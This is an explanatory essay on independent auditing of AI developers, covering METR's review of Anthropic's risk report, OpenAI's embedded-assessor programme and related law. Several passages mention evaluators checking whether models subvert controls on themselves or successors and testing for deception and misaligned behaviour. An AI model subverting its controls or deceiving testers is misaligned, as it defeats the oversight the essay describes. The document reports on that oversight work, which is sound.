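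### Public and private estimates

In August 2026, as METR began its work, Anthropic published a risk report that included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on both the public report and a private version, so METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written for a smaller audience.

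In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator suggested a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

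The public statement was misleading, though not false. Anthropic's best guess was below two, but the statement left out that the guess was close to two and that the company thought the true figure might be above it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, after reading METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been passed already.

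Comparing two versions of a document is a simple form of audit that requires no theory of what anyone was thinking. METR could see which words had changed, but could not tell from the documents alone why Anthropic preferred the shorter statement for the public. The company may have wanted to sound reassuring, or an editor may have thought a paragraph of qualifications would confuse people. An interview with whoever cut the paragraph, or the comments on an intermediate draft, might distinguish between these explanations.

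### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI models.

Apollo plans to investigate the broadest question, which is whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. It plans to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

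METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including behaviour the company's own tests may have missed. METR is to set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on an assessment of the company's monitoring. Goodfire is to study the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some findings.

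Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

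These four assignments examine the evidence available to OpenAI's decision-makers more than what they did with it. Transluce may read the documents in which the company argues that a system is safe, and may discover that the tests behind them are poor. But none of the assignments is to find out how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, so the programme leaves out part of what Brundage and colleagues wanted from an audit of the whole company.

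### What employees may tell an evaluator

Investigating a launch would require talking to staff, which is among the most restricted parts of the programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees at all. Apollo may talk freely only with people whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried NPR's report.

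None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx asked what sort of "employee" could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and without Slack. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships, that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

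Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that her team fixed the release date before the test results arrived, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for a dated plan. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo finds no such plan, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

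Attestation protects against honest mistakes, which are fairly common when people explain events at work. It also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm a remark that is accurate but unwelcome. If employees make 100 remarks, 80 of them accurate, and OpenAI confirms half of the accurate ones and none of the mistaken ones, it refuses to confirm 60, of which 40 are accurate. A refusal should then lower Apollo's confidence in a remark from 80 to 67 per cent, so Apollo would be wrong to discard the remark. Members of the public, who don't know what the remark was, can do little with the knowledge that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

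The reporters who investigated the April 2025 launch did not need the company's confirmation to publish what employees told them. An embedded evaluator under Apollo's terms would have had better evidence about the model but less freedom to report who had objected to releasing it. She would also have depended on staff being willing to speak, and the autumn's dismissals may have made them less willing.

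OpenAI's power to redact is similar to Anthropic's, with some limits. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disagreements to the committee.

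*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding about how the company reached a decision, which nobody can exploit and the company can't repair.

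### The dispute with Apollo

The right to complain in public proved useful within three weeks. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, posted that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assessment. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI had announced in November that Apollo would assess its four claims in two stages. For the first, it promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.) "Selected" doesn't specify how many models or how much of their training OpenAI would open, which leaves room for honest disagreement about what it promised. The plural "models" is hard to reconcile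 with Meinke's description, but he may have been describing only the access OpenAI had offered so far, and OpenAI may have planned to offer more later.

One claim Apollo has to test is that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls. A single clear example would disprove it, so even narrow access could produce an important result, but narrow access can do little to support the claim. If a model's training has ten parts and a problem lies in one of them, an evaluator who sees one part at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the company chooses the part, the evaluator can't calculate that chance. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale similarly said the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

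METR also agreed to begin with a single training run, so a narrow scope is not in itself a sign of bad faith. OpenAI has to protect valuable models, and its staff must spend time helping the assessors. But OpenAI also decides what the assessors can access, and it has an interest in their verdict. Apollo's best protection is that its eventual reports can list the questions it could not assess, and readers should read that list before the conclusions.

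### Payment and independence

Neither METR nor Transluce took money from the company it was assessing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and desks. METR can afford to work unpaid because it has other backers, who it says committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

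Removing the fee solves only part of the problem. In the Gujarat experiment, plants stopped both paying and choosing their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models also needs the companies to invite it back. METR uses the tokens that AI companies provide for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it would lose resources for all three if the companies withdrew their support.

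There is no sign that this softened METR's conclusions about Anthropic. METR disclosed the redactions prominently and disagreed with the company about the threshold. But some of the auditors at the Gujarat plants were honest too, and independence rules exist so that readers don't have to guess which auditors are honest.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire's role at OpenAI is the hardest to classify by that standard. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's presence gives the public less assurance than METR's does because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though its research on OpenAI's models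 may still be excellent.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflicts of interest and such "cool off periods". Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and urge experiments with other ways of paying auditors. A body like the PCAOB would inspect the auditors. A central fund that assigned evaluators at random would be closer to the Gujarat experiment, but only a few organisations worldwide could currently do the work.

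### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its November programme fulfils its commitments under the accord. Because the pledge allows either auditors or evaluators, a company could plausibly keep it by inviting one organisation to test one model, without letting anyone examine how the company makes decisions.

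In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have an independent audit every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, does not require audits. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also say how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all.

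SB 53 regulates redactions in the documents it requires companies to publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An investigator could therefore compare the public and private versions later, as METR did with Anthropic's estimate, even if the company had not invited the investigator in when it wrote them.

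Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, commit to using qualified independent evaluators for their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce its power to evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access, including to source code.

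If OpenAI turns down a request from Transluce, Transluce can say so in its report. OpenAI could be fined under the AI Act for refusing the AI Office access to a model on the European market.
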